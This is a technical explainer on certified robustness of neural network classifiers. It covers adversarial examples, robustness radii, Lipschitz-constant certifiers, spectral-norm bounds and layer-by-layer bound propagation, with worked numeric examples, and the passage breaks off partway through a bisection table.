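# Robustness certificates for neural network predictions: how they are generated, what they guarantee, and how they are used to inform operators and control commands

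## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a stated size to a particular input would change the class that a neural network predicts for it. Researchers began working seriously on such proofs around 2017, after finding that accurate image classifiers could fail on images altered too slightly for a person to notice, and that defenses that had passed their tests later failed against new attacks. Certificates matter most when an operator or control system acts on a prediction immediately. Methods for generating certificates are well developed, but only a few studies have examined how to show certificates to operators or how to make a command depend on them.

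### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which are set by training on examples. A classifier is a network that gives each class k a score fₖ(x) on the input x and predicts the class with the highest score, written arg maxₖ fₖ(x). The margin over a competing class is the predicted class's score minus the competitor's. The prediction can change only if some margin falls to zero or below, so to prove that the prediction is stable, it is enough to prove that every margin stays positive.

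A perturbation is any change to the input, whether made by an attacker or caused by noise. An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation chosen to make the classifier err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a fast method for making them. The method determines whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes each pixel in that direction by the same small amount. An imperceptible change of this kind made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, assign a photograph to a different class. Another network misclassified 89.4% of the examples made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

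*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that perturbations that change a network's prediction take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. It adds that the mathematics does not assume intent. A certificate covers every perturbation up to its stated size, whether it comes from sensor noise or an attacker.

### What tests against known attacks leave open

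In this literature, an attack is a procedure that searches for a perturbation that changes the predicted class. A successful attack proves that such a perturbation exists by producing one. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. Trying every input is infeasible. Even if each pixel of a 28 by 28 grey image can only rise by one brightness step, fall by one or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ versions, or about 10³⁷⁴.

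Defenses that withstood their designers' tests have repeatedly failed against later attacks. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to resist attacks, withstood the attack that its designers tried. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the attack had failed for superficial reasons and that small modifications made it work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, asked designers to test against adaptive attacks, which are built after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then circumvented thirteen published defenses whose designers had attempted such tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that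 a newer defense had only very small robustness and that standard off-the-shelf test tools do not suffice.

A defense without a proof can still be strong. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that exact analysis of small networks trained with strong empirical defenses can confirm that they are highly robust. Tests alone could not have established this. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) described an arms race between attacks and defenses, and proposed to escape it by bounding the effect of all attacks of a given size at once.

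### Norms and radii

The size of a change to an input is measured with a norm. If δ is the list of changes to the input's d values, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of that list, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. For an input with two values, the points within a fixed distance of it fill a circle under the ℓ2 norm and a square under the ℓ∞ norm.

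A radius means little unless its norm is stated, because the norm determines how an attacker can distribute a change across pixels. An ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 is enough to move one pixel through its whole range of 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. An ℓ∞ limit restricts each pixel separately but lets all of them change at once, so on the 28-by-28 image an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.8.

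The robustness radius of a prediction is the distance from the input to the nearest input that the classifier puts in another class:

R(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : the class of x + δ differs from the class of x }.

The definition uses an infimum (the greatest lower bound of a set) rather than a minimum because a nearest such input may not exist. Where two classes meet, their scores tie, and the tie-breaking rule may favour the original class. Inputs assigned to the other class can then be arbitrarily close to the boundary, with none of them the closest. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) defines the radius relative to the true class, so a misclassified input has radius zero. This suits evaluation on labelled data, but the true class is unknown when a system is running, so the definition above uses the predicted class.

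For most networks, the robustness radius R(x) cannot be computed in reasonable time. A certified radius r is a proven lower bound on R(x), so every perturbation smaller than r leaves the class unchanged. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because a perturbation that changes the class cannot be smaller than R(x). If a proof covers every perturbation smaller than 0.2 and an attack succeeds with one of size 0.5, R(x) is between 0.2 and 0.5.

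Some certifiers, the programs that generate certificates, return only yes or no for a perturbation size ε that the user fixes in advance. In a deployed system, ε would usually be the disturbance bound, the largest perturbation that the designers assume can occur. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof language Lean, describes the standard check. The certifier computes lower and upper limits on each class's score that hold for every input within ε of the original. If the lower limit for the predicted class exceeds the upper limits for all the others, no perturbation within ε can change the prediction.

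Other certifiers return a radius, which is more informative than a yes or no because it covers every smaller ε and shows how much room a prediction has to spare. A yes-or-no certifier can also be used to find a radius by repeatedly halving the interval between a yes and a no. If the result is no at 0.4 and yes at 0.2, the next value to try is 0.3, and so on. The largest ε that gets a yes is a certified radius.

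### A linear example by hand

For a linear classifier the robustness radius has an exact formula. Suppose a classifier takes two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and decides whether a path is "clear" or "blocked":

- score of "clear" = 4x₁ + 5x₂
- score of "blocked" = x₁ + x₂

For the readings (1, 0.5) the scores are 6.5 and 1.5. The classifier predicts "clear" with a margin of 5.

The margin as a function of the readings is 3x₁ + 4x₂, where (3, 4) is the difference between the two classes' weights. A perturbation δ changes the margin by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this sum can fall no lower than −‖(3, 4)‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, which is −5‖δ‖₂. To use up a margin of 5, a perturbation must have a Euclidean length of at least 1. The general rule is

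R = margin / ‖difference of the weights‖₂ = 5 / 5 = 1.

The bound is exact because a perturbation directly toward the boundary reaches it at that distance. Subtracting (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, changes the readings to (0.4, −0.3), where both scores are 0.1. Any further step in the same direction changes the prediction to "blocked".

In the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weight differences, 3 + 4 = 7, and the radius is 5/7, or about 0.71. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that with more than two classes, one computes the quotient for each competing class and takes the smallest. An exact formula does not make a classifier robust, because a linear classifier with small margins and large weights gets exact certificates with tiny radii.

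No such formula exists for deep networks because their effective weights depend on the input. The layers are separated by a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, the network behaves like a linear classifier and the quotient applies. But a perturbation can switch units on or off, and each new pattern of active units has its own weights. The number of possible patterns doubles with every unit. The margin alone therefore gives little information about robustness. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard deep network classified a small photograph with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero.

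The DeepFool method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximates the network as linear around the current input, steps to the decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. The perturbations it finds are short but not necessarily the shortest, so their length is an upper bound on the robustness radius and cannot serve as a certificate.

Deciding whether a ReLU network's prediction is robust at a given ε is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Li and colleagues add that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee a certified radius that is a fixed fraction of the true one.

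### Soundness, completeness and abstention

A certifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that is not robust. An unsound certifier can issue a false certificate, meaning that some input within the certified radius is classified differently. Soundness is necessary for a certifier to be useful but not sufficient, because a program that never certifies anything is also sound. Murray (2026) calls such a certifier vacuous in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

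A certifier is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every prediction that is robust. Most practical certifiers are sound but incomplete, and the two-sensor classifier shows why. If each reading can vary by up to 0.6, the prediction is robust, because the exact ℓ∞ radius is 0.71. But the yes-or-no check fails because it bounds each score separately. The score of "clear" could drop to 6.5 − 9 × 0.6 = 1.1, and the score of "blocked" could rise to 1.5 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.7, so the ranges overlap. No single pair of readings produces both of these worst cases. Used this way, the check certifies only up to 5/11, or about 0.45.

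A certifier abstains, issuing no certificate, when it cannot complete a proof. If an incomplete certifier abstains, the prediction may be fragile, or the method may be too loose to prove it robust. When a complete certifier finishes its run without issuing a certificate, the network assigns another class to some input within ε.

### Test-set figures and certificates for the input at hand

Research papers mostly report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) calls this verified robust accuracy. If the certifier is sound, the figure is a lower bound on the share of test inputs for which the classifier is correct and actually robust at that radius. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small network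 on images of handwritten digits and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its test error above 35%, which is a certified accuracy of 65%. The test error without an attack was 4.2%.

Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0, using the best noise setting for each radius.

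These figures describe a test set, and computing them offline requires the correct labels. They help an engineer choose between models and estimate how often a certifier will abstain in service. However, an operator cannot tell from a certified accuracy of 65% whether the current image belongs to that 65%. Better training cannot remove this problem, because no useful classifier is robust everywhere. Some inputs always lie next to the boundary between two classes.

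In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) call the offline figure a distributional guarantee and contrast it with an individual guarantee, a certificate computed online for the input just received. That input may already be perturbed, and the system never sees the clean original. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, the certificate still covers the original if the certified radius exceeds the size of the perturbation, because distance is symmetric. The model then assigns both inputs the same class. Fischer and colleagues show that this argument does not hold for image rotations, because rotating an image back does not restore the original pixels exactly.

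Only an online certificate can inform an operator at the moment of decision, or a gate, the component that releases or blocks a command while the system is running. Its usefulness depends on speed, which varies enormously between methods. The check that Murray studies takes milliseconds per input, while Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph in 2019.

### The parts of a certificate

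The shortest form of a certificate, as in *Robust Privacy* (2026), consists of a radius, a norm and the assertion that the prediction stays the same within that radius, measured in that norm. Anyone relying on the certificate later needs more information, so the table lists the parts of a full certificate, with the values from the two-sensor example.

| Part | Two-sensor example | Why it matters |
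|---|---|---|
| Model | the two score formulas | retraining changes the weights and voids the proof |
| Input | (1, 0.5) | the radius differs from input to input |
| Class | "clear" | the proof covers this prediction, right or wrong |
| Norm | ℓ2 | a radius of 1 in ℓ∞ would be false here |
| Radius | 1 | larger perturbations fall outside the proof |
| Method | exact linear formula | each method has its own assumptions |
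| Error probability | 0 | methods that rely on random sampling can err |

The error probability is the chance that the sampling procedure issues a certificate that does not hold. Cohen and colleagues capped it at 0.1% in most of their experiments.

The method in nearly all current certificates belongs to one of three families, which Massena and colleagues also distinguish. Lipschitz certifiers divide the margin by a proven limit on how fast the scores can change, much as the linear formula does. Formal verification either computes bounds on the scores layer by layer, for all inputs within ε at once, or runs an exact search for one that changes the class. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, takes a vote among the network's predictions, and derives a radius for the resulting smoothed classifier from how lopsided the vote is.

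## Certificates from a limit on how fast the scores can change

The margin of the two-sensor classifier could change by at most 5 per unit of Euclidean distance, which fixed its radius. The margins of deep networks also have a top rate of change, and any proven upper limit on that rate yields a certificate. Such a limit is a Lipschitz constant. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

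|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂.

If g is the margin over a competing class, a perturbation of length r can lower it by at most L · r. A margin m therefore stays positive under every perturbation shorter than m / L. Overestimating L makes the certified radius smaller than it could be, and underestimating L can make the certificate false.

### Deriving the margin constant

A standard layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector b and applies the ReLU. Tobler and colleagues derive the constant by following two inputs, u and v, through the network and limiting the distance between them after each step:

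1. **Weights.** The vector b cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, which leaves W(u − v). The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector, so the new distance is at most ‖W‖₂ · ‖u − v‖₂.
2. **ReLU.** This step never increases a distance. Two positive numbers stay as far apart as they were, two negative numbers both become zero, and a negative number paired with a positive one moves toward it.
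3. **All hidden layers.** Each layer multiplies the distance by at most its spectral norm, so the hidden layers together multiply it by at most the product of their norms.
4. **Last layer.** This layer has one row of weights per class and no ReLU. The margin of class i over class j depends on the difference between their rows, wᵢ − wⱼ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the margin changes by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂ per unit of distance in the last hidden layer.

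For a network with n layers, the margin Lipschitz constant is therefore

Lᵢⱼ = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖Wₙ₋₁‖₂,

and the certified radius is the smallest quotient over all competing classes:

r = minⱼ (margin over class j) / Lᵢⱼ.

For a network with a single layer, this is the exact linear formula again.

Simpler versions treat the last layer more crudely. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) gives the radius as margin / (√2 · L), where L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores. The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which the predicted class's score falls while the competitor's rises by the same amount. The norm of a row difference is at most √2 times the last layer's spectral norm, so the version with row differences gives a radius at least as large.

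Suppose a network with three classes predicts "clear" and its hidden layers have a combined constant of 2.

| Competing class | Margin | Norm of row difference | Margin constant | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blocked" | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 1.2 / 3 = 0.4 |
| "uncertain" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5 |

The certified radius is 0.4. The runner-up, "uncertain", has the smaller margin, but "blocked" limits the radius because its margin can shrink almost twice as fast. A certifier that checked only the runner-up would report 0.5, which the proof does not support.

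### Constants computed once, a cheap check for each prediction

The margin constants depend only on the weights, so a certifier can compute them once, after training, and store them. For each prediction it then needs only the scores the network has already produced and one stored constant per competing class. It certifies the prediction for a disturbance bound ε if every margin exceeds Lᵢⱼ · ε, and abstains otherwise. In the example, it certifies the prediction at ε = 0.3 because 1.2 exceeds 0.9 and 0.8 exceeds 0.48. At ε = 0.45 it abstains because 1.2 is less than 1.35.

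This division of labour suits online use. The number of operations in the check grows only with the number of classes and has a fixed maximum, so engineers can know the worst-case delay before deployment. Tobler and colleagues measured about 8 milliseconds per prediction on a laptop, including the time to read and print text, regardless of the size of the network. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds the check into the network. Certifying all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, took under half a second on a graphics processor. Randomized smoothing took more than ten hours on the same images.

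The first stage can be slow, and it must be repeated whenever the weights change. For one CIFAR-10 network, Tobler and colleagues' program took tens of hours to compute the constants in exact fractions. Murray reduced this to 19.5 seconds by using ordinary computer arithmetic and adding a bound on its rounding error.

### Why the spectral norm must be approached from above

No finite procedure gives the spectral norm of a general matrix exactly, so certifiers approximate it. The usual method, power iteration, starts from a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The vector turns toward the direction that W stretches most, and the estimate is the stretch in the current direction, ‖Wv‖₂ / ‖v‖₂. W stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate is never too high. An estimate that is too low lowers the Lipschitz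 constant, and the radius may then be too large.

Power iteration can also be slow when the two largest stretches are close in size, and it can fail if the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of the largest stretch.

Gram iteration, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approaches the norm from above. It relies on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm. The method replaces W with WᵀW, whose spectral norm is the square of the original, and repeats this several times. Each squaring makes the largest stretch more dominant, so the Frobenius norm comes closer to the spectral norm. Taking one square root per squaring then gives a bound for the original matrix:

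‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖Aₖ‖_F^(1/2ᵏ), where A₀ = W and Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ᵀAₖ₋₁.

A matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and the other by 2 shows the difference. Its spectral norm is 3. In this example, power iteration starts from the vector (1, 1).

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.550 | 3.606 |
| 1 | 2.859 | 3.138 |
| 2 | 2.969 | 3.014 |
| 3 | 2.994 | 3.0003 |

If a margin of 3 depended on this matrix alone, the correct radius would be 1. If stopped immediately, power iteration would give a radius of 1.18, which is unsafe because it is too large, while Gram iteration would give 0.83, which is safe but smaller than necessary.

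In an experiment by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that the method still gives an upper bound if any other consistent matrix norm replaces the Frobenius norm. (A norm is consistent if the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms.)

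The rounds of iteration are worth the extra computation. Murray found that the Frobenius norm and a similar closed formula, used without iteration, overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Over all layers, these errors multiply to a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, which leaves no usable certificate.

Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices, whereas power iteration only multiplies a matrix by a vector. This is a problem for convolutional layers, which apply one small filter at every position of an image and correspond to enormous matrices. Delattre and colleagues avoid building such a matrix by using a Fourier transform, which splits it into many small ones if the filter wraps around at the image's edges. The largest norm among the small matrices is the norm of the layer.

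Power iteration can still be used in training, where a slightly low estimate does no harm as long as a sound bound replaces it before anyone relies on a certificate. Using sound constants need not greatly reduce the share of inputs that can be certified. On a network for handwritten digits, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3 with Gram iteration, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program of Leino and colleagues, which uses power iteration.

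### Why ordinary networks get tiny radii

Multiplying the layers' norms assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction the previous layer stretched most, which is seldom true of real layers. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the bound is about a million.

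Delattre and Cao cite a linear network of 110 layers whose true constant is about 235 but whose product bound is about 10¹⁰. With that bound, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of one billionth. Computing the exact constant of a network with ReLUs is NP-hard, so using it instead of the bound is impractical for large networks.

Even the true constant is often large, because ordinary training rewards correct predictions and does nothing to limit how steeply the scores change between training examples. Scaling down all the last layer's weights does not help, because the margins shrink by the same factor as the constants. Training has to increase the ratio of the margins to the constants.

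### Training against the certificate

Leino and colleagues made this ratio part of the training objective. Their globally robust networks have one additional class, which means "not certified". Its score is the highest that any competitor could reach relative to the predicted class within ε:

score of "not certified" = maxⱼ (fⱼ(x) + ε · Lᵢⱼ).

Suppose "clear" in the earlier example scores 5, so "blocked" scores 3.8 and "uncertain" scores 4.2. At ε = 0.3 the additional class scores 4.7, so the network returns "clear" with a certificate. At ε = 0.45 the additional class scores 5.15, which is higher than the score for "clear", so the system abstains.

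The additional class is never the correct label, so standard training penalises a correct prediction that cannot be certified much as it penalises a wrong one. Training can reduce this penalty by widening the network's margins or lowering its constants. Because the constants enter the objective as products of norms, training also favours weights for which the product bound is fairly tight. Leino and colleagues found a lower limit on the true constant by searching for pairs of inputs between which the scores change as fast as possible. This lower limit reached 83% of the product bound on handwritten digits, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On ordinary networks the bounds were several orders of magnitude larger.

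With this method, the researchers certified 58% of CIFAR-10 test images as correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), some 7 percentage points more than the best earlier method without random sampling. They estimated that a perfectly tight constant would have raised the figure to at most 64%.

A single constant for all inputs must be high enough for the steepest part of the network, even if no realistic input lies there. However, Leino and colleagues proved that if a classifier's predictions on a finite set of points can be certified with constants specific to each point, then another classifier makes the same predictions on those points and can be certified on all of them with one global constant. The proof constructs a function that rises at the same rate everywhere with distance from the boundary. It does not show that training can find such a function, and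 the evidence on this is mixed. For Tobler and colleagues' digit network, attacks showed that the share of test images that are robust is at most 1.72 percentage points higher than the share certified. For their CIFAR-10 network, Murray reports that 20.5% of test images were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

### Layers with a constant of 1

A more direct approach is to build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product of the layers' constants is then at most 1 at any depth, and the radius is at least the margin divided by √2. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but the resulting layer shrinks differences between inputs in most directions. Over many layers these differences become small, and so do the margins.

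Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. A matrix is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Since every direction has a stretch of exactly 1, the product bound over such layers has no slack. Designers have several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. The Cayley transform, for instance, computes W = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) from a matrix A that training can adjust freely, provided that Aᵀ = −A. Another design, the convex potential layer, computes

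x − (2 / ‖W‖₂²) · W · ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

which has a constant of at most 1 for any W, although its weights are not orthogonal.

The ReLU is a poor match for these layers because it discards all differences between negative values. Many designs replace it with MinMax, which sorts the values in pairs and therefore keeps all of them. Leino and colleagues found that this substitution also substantially improved the certified accuracy of their networks.

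### Scaling to billions of parameters

Until recently, most networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and larger ones performed little better. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) attributes this largely to the computation needed to keep matrices orthogonal. Earlier methods rebuilt each orthogonal matrix from other parameters at every training step. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. Computing a rotation exactly takes a lot of computation, but the steps in large networks are so small that the first few terms of a series are accurate enough. The small errors from this approximation accumulate, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

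LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel of an image preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The network therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes the results with orthogonal matrices.

The table shows the results without additional training images. The last four columns give certified accuracy. Radii are ℓ2 distances, rounded from 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

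| Test set | Parameters | Accuracy | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, model trained for 0.14 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, model trained for 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

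On ImageNet, the best earlier Lipschitz network reached a certified accuracy of 14.2% at a radius of 1. Much of the gain came from making networks larger. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not help. On the small CIFAR datasets, certified accuracy began to fall as networks grew, and Hu and colleagues countered this by adding synthetic images to the training data. With these images, a network with 512 million parameters certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.14.

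These radii are still small. A distance of 0.14 is enough to change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps. Training for the larger radius also lowered ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by 16 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues had already used randomized smoothing to certify a larger share of ImageNet at 0.5 than LipNeXt does at 0.14, though with a small probability of error and far more computation per image.

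The approach also suits only some networks and norms. Delattre and Cao point out that standard self-attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its internal scores grow with the square of the input. Some variants have a finite constant, but their bounds grow with the length of the input and become useless for long inputs. Leino and colleagues note that the corresponding product bound is loose for the ℓ∞ norm, for which other certifiers work better.

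### Local constants

A certificate concerns only the inputs near x, so the constant only has to hold there. This local constant can be much smaller than a global one because many ReLUs cannot switch on or off within a small ball around x, while a global bound has to allow for every ReLU being on or off.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses this information layer by layer. The algorithm first runs the network on x. At each layer, it computes how fast each unit's input can change and multiplies this rate by the radius of the ball to get the range of values the unit can receive. It uses this range to find the lowest and highest slope that the unit's activation function can have there. It then solves a small optimisation problem to bound the combined effect of the layers so far, and passes the result to the next layer. Because the algorithm tracks how successive layers interact,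 it also avoids the product bound's assumption that all the worst directions line up. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers.

The method has three variants. The most accurate solves an optimisation problem with a separate multiplier for each unit, a faster one uses a single multiplier per layer, and the fastest replaces the optimisation with a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani recommend the formula for online tasks and the most accurate variant for safety certification.

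One test used a 30-layer network with randomly generated weights, for which the product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The rate of change at the chosen input was 0.0015, and no valid local constant can be lower than that. As the ball shrank, the bounds from the two optimising variants fell close to this value. Trained networks leave less room for improvement. On a digit classifier trained to have smooth scores, the product bound was only 236, and the local method produced certified radii 6.14 times as large on average. That average covers 20 inputs and does not separate the benefit of looking locally from the benefit of tracking how layers interact.

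A local constant holds only inside the ball for which the algorithm computed it, so the certified radius cannot exceed the radius of that ball. Suppose the margin over the only competing class is 1.2 and the global margin constant is 3, which gives a certified radius of 0.4. If the local constant in a ball of radius 0.5 is 2, dividing the margin by it gives 0.6, but the certified radius is limited to 0.5. In a ball of radius 1, the local constant might be 2.5, which would give a certified radius of 0.48. A larger ball raises the limit but usually also raises the constant, so the certifier has to try several sizes and keep the largest certified radius.

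The main drawback of local constants is that they cannot be computed in advance, because every input has its own. Leino and colleagues note that memory use also grows with the number of inputs processed together. Their globally robust networks certified more CIFAR-10 images than an earlier method that used local constants in both training and certification, so a local bound does not make up for training that lets the scores change quickly. Leino and colleagues suggest slower methods as a fallback when the global bound is insufficient. An online system could then use the stored constants to certify most predictions immediately, and only the abstentions would need a computation specific to the input.

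## Certificates from bounds computed layer by layer and from exact search

The product bounds of Lipschitz certifiers are loose under the ℓ∞ norm. Formal verification instead fixes a perturbation size ε and bounds the network's scores for all inputs within ε of the original. The fastest methods make a single pass through the network and sometimes fail to certify predictions that are robust. The slowest keep searching until they find either a proof of robustness or a perturbation within ε that changes the class.

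### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method gives every number in the network a range instead of a value. It takes the network, an input x and a size ε, and starts with the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε for each input value. If c lists the midpoints of the ranges that enter a layer and r lists their half-widths, multiplying by the weights W and adding b gives ranges with

midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W| r,

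where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range separately. At the last layer, the method returns a lower limit on each margin, and if all these limits are positive, the prediction has a certificate. The computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes is small enough to follow by hand:

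- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- margin = h₂ − 2h₁

At the input (1.0, 0.5), h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 1.5 and the margin is 0.5. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, so h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and h₂ between 1.3 and 1.7. The lower limit on the margin is 1.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.1, so the method fails to certify the prediction. For any ε up to 0.25, the limit is 0.5 − 6ε, which is positive only when ε is below 1/12, or about 0.083.

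The prediction is in fact robust at 0.1. h₂ can be as low as 1.3 only if x₁ is 0.9, and h₁ can be as high as 0.7 only if x₁ is 1.1, so both cannot happen at once. Interval bounds do not account for the fact that both units depend on the same inputs, and the resulting looseness usually grows with every layer. A failure to certify is therefore inconclusive, as with any incomplete certifier.

Training can compensate for much of the looseness. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that interval bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but that a suitable training objective and schedule adapt the network until the bounds are tight. Networks trained this way had higher certified accuracy than those trained with more sophisticated methods of the time.

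### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps the dependence on the inputs that intervals discard. It bounds the margin from below by a linear function of the input, in four steps:

1. **Ranges.** For each hidden unit, the method finds limits l and u on the number z that enters the ReLU, either with intervals or by applying the later steps to that unit.
2. **Lines.** If l is at least 0, the unit's output is simply z. If u is at most 0, the output is 0. Otherwise the unit is unstable, meaning that it can be on or off, and its output lies between two lines: at least αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l).
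3. **Substitution.** Starting from the margin and working backward, the method replaces each unit with one of its lines. It uses the lower line where the unit raises the margin and the upper line where the unit reduces it.
4. **Worst case.** What remains is a bound of the form a·x + b. Its lowest value within ε of the input x is a·x + b − ε‖a‖₁ under the ℓ∞ norm, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in a. Under the ℓ2 norm, ‖a‖₂ takes its place.

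In the example, both hidden units stay on at ε = 0.1, so no approximation is necessary. The margin is (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂, and its lowest value is 0.5 − 4ε. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.1, which certifies a prediction that interval bounds could not certify. The certified radius is 0.125. It is exact because both units stay on for all ε below 0.25, and at ε = 0.125 the perturbed input (1.125, 0.375) brings the margin to zero.

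With unstable units, the bound depends on the choice of α. Consider a network with one input and

margin = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5),

evaluated at x = 0 with ε = 1. The true margin never falls below 0.1, which it reaches at x = 0.5. If the second unit's lower line has slope 0, the linear bound is −0.4, no better than intervals. A slope of 0.25 raises it to −0.15, and no other slope does better. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a refinement called α-CROWN that searches for good slopes automatically by gradient ascent. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an imperfect search costs tightness and never soundness.

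Even with the best slopes, this prediction remains uncertified although it is robust.

### Finding a radius by bisection

Each run of these methods gives a yes or no for one ε, so finding a radius requires repeatedly halving a range of ε values. The table shows four tests for the two-input network, starting from the range 0 to 0.2.

| Test | ε for intervals | Lower limit on margin | Certified? | ε for linear bounds | Lower limit on margin | Certified? |
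|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
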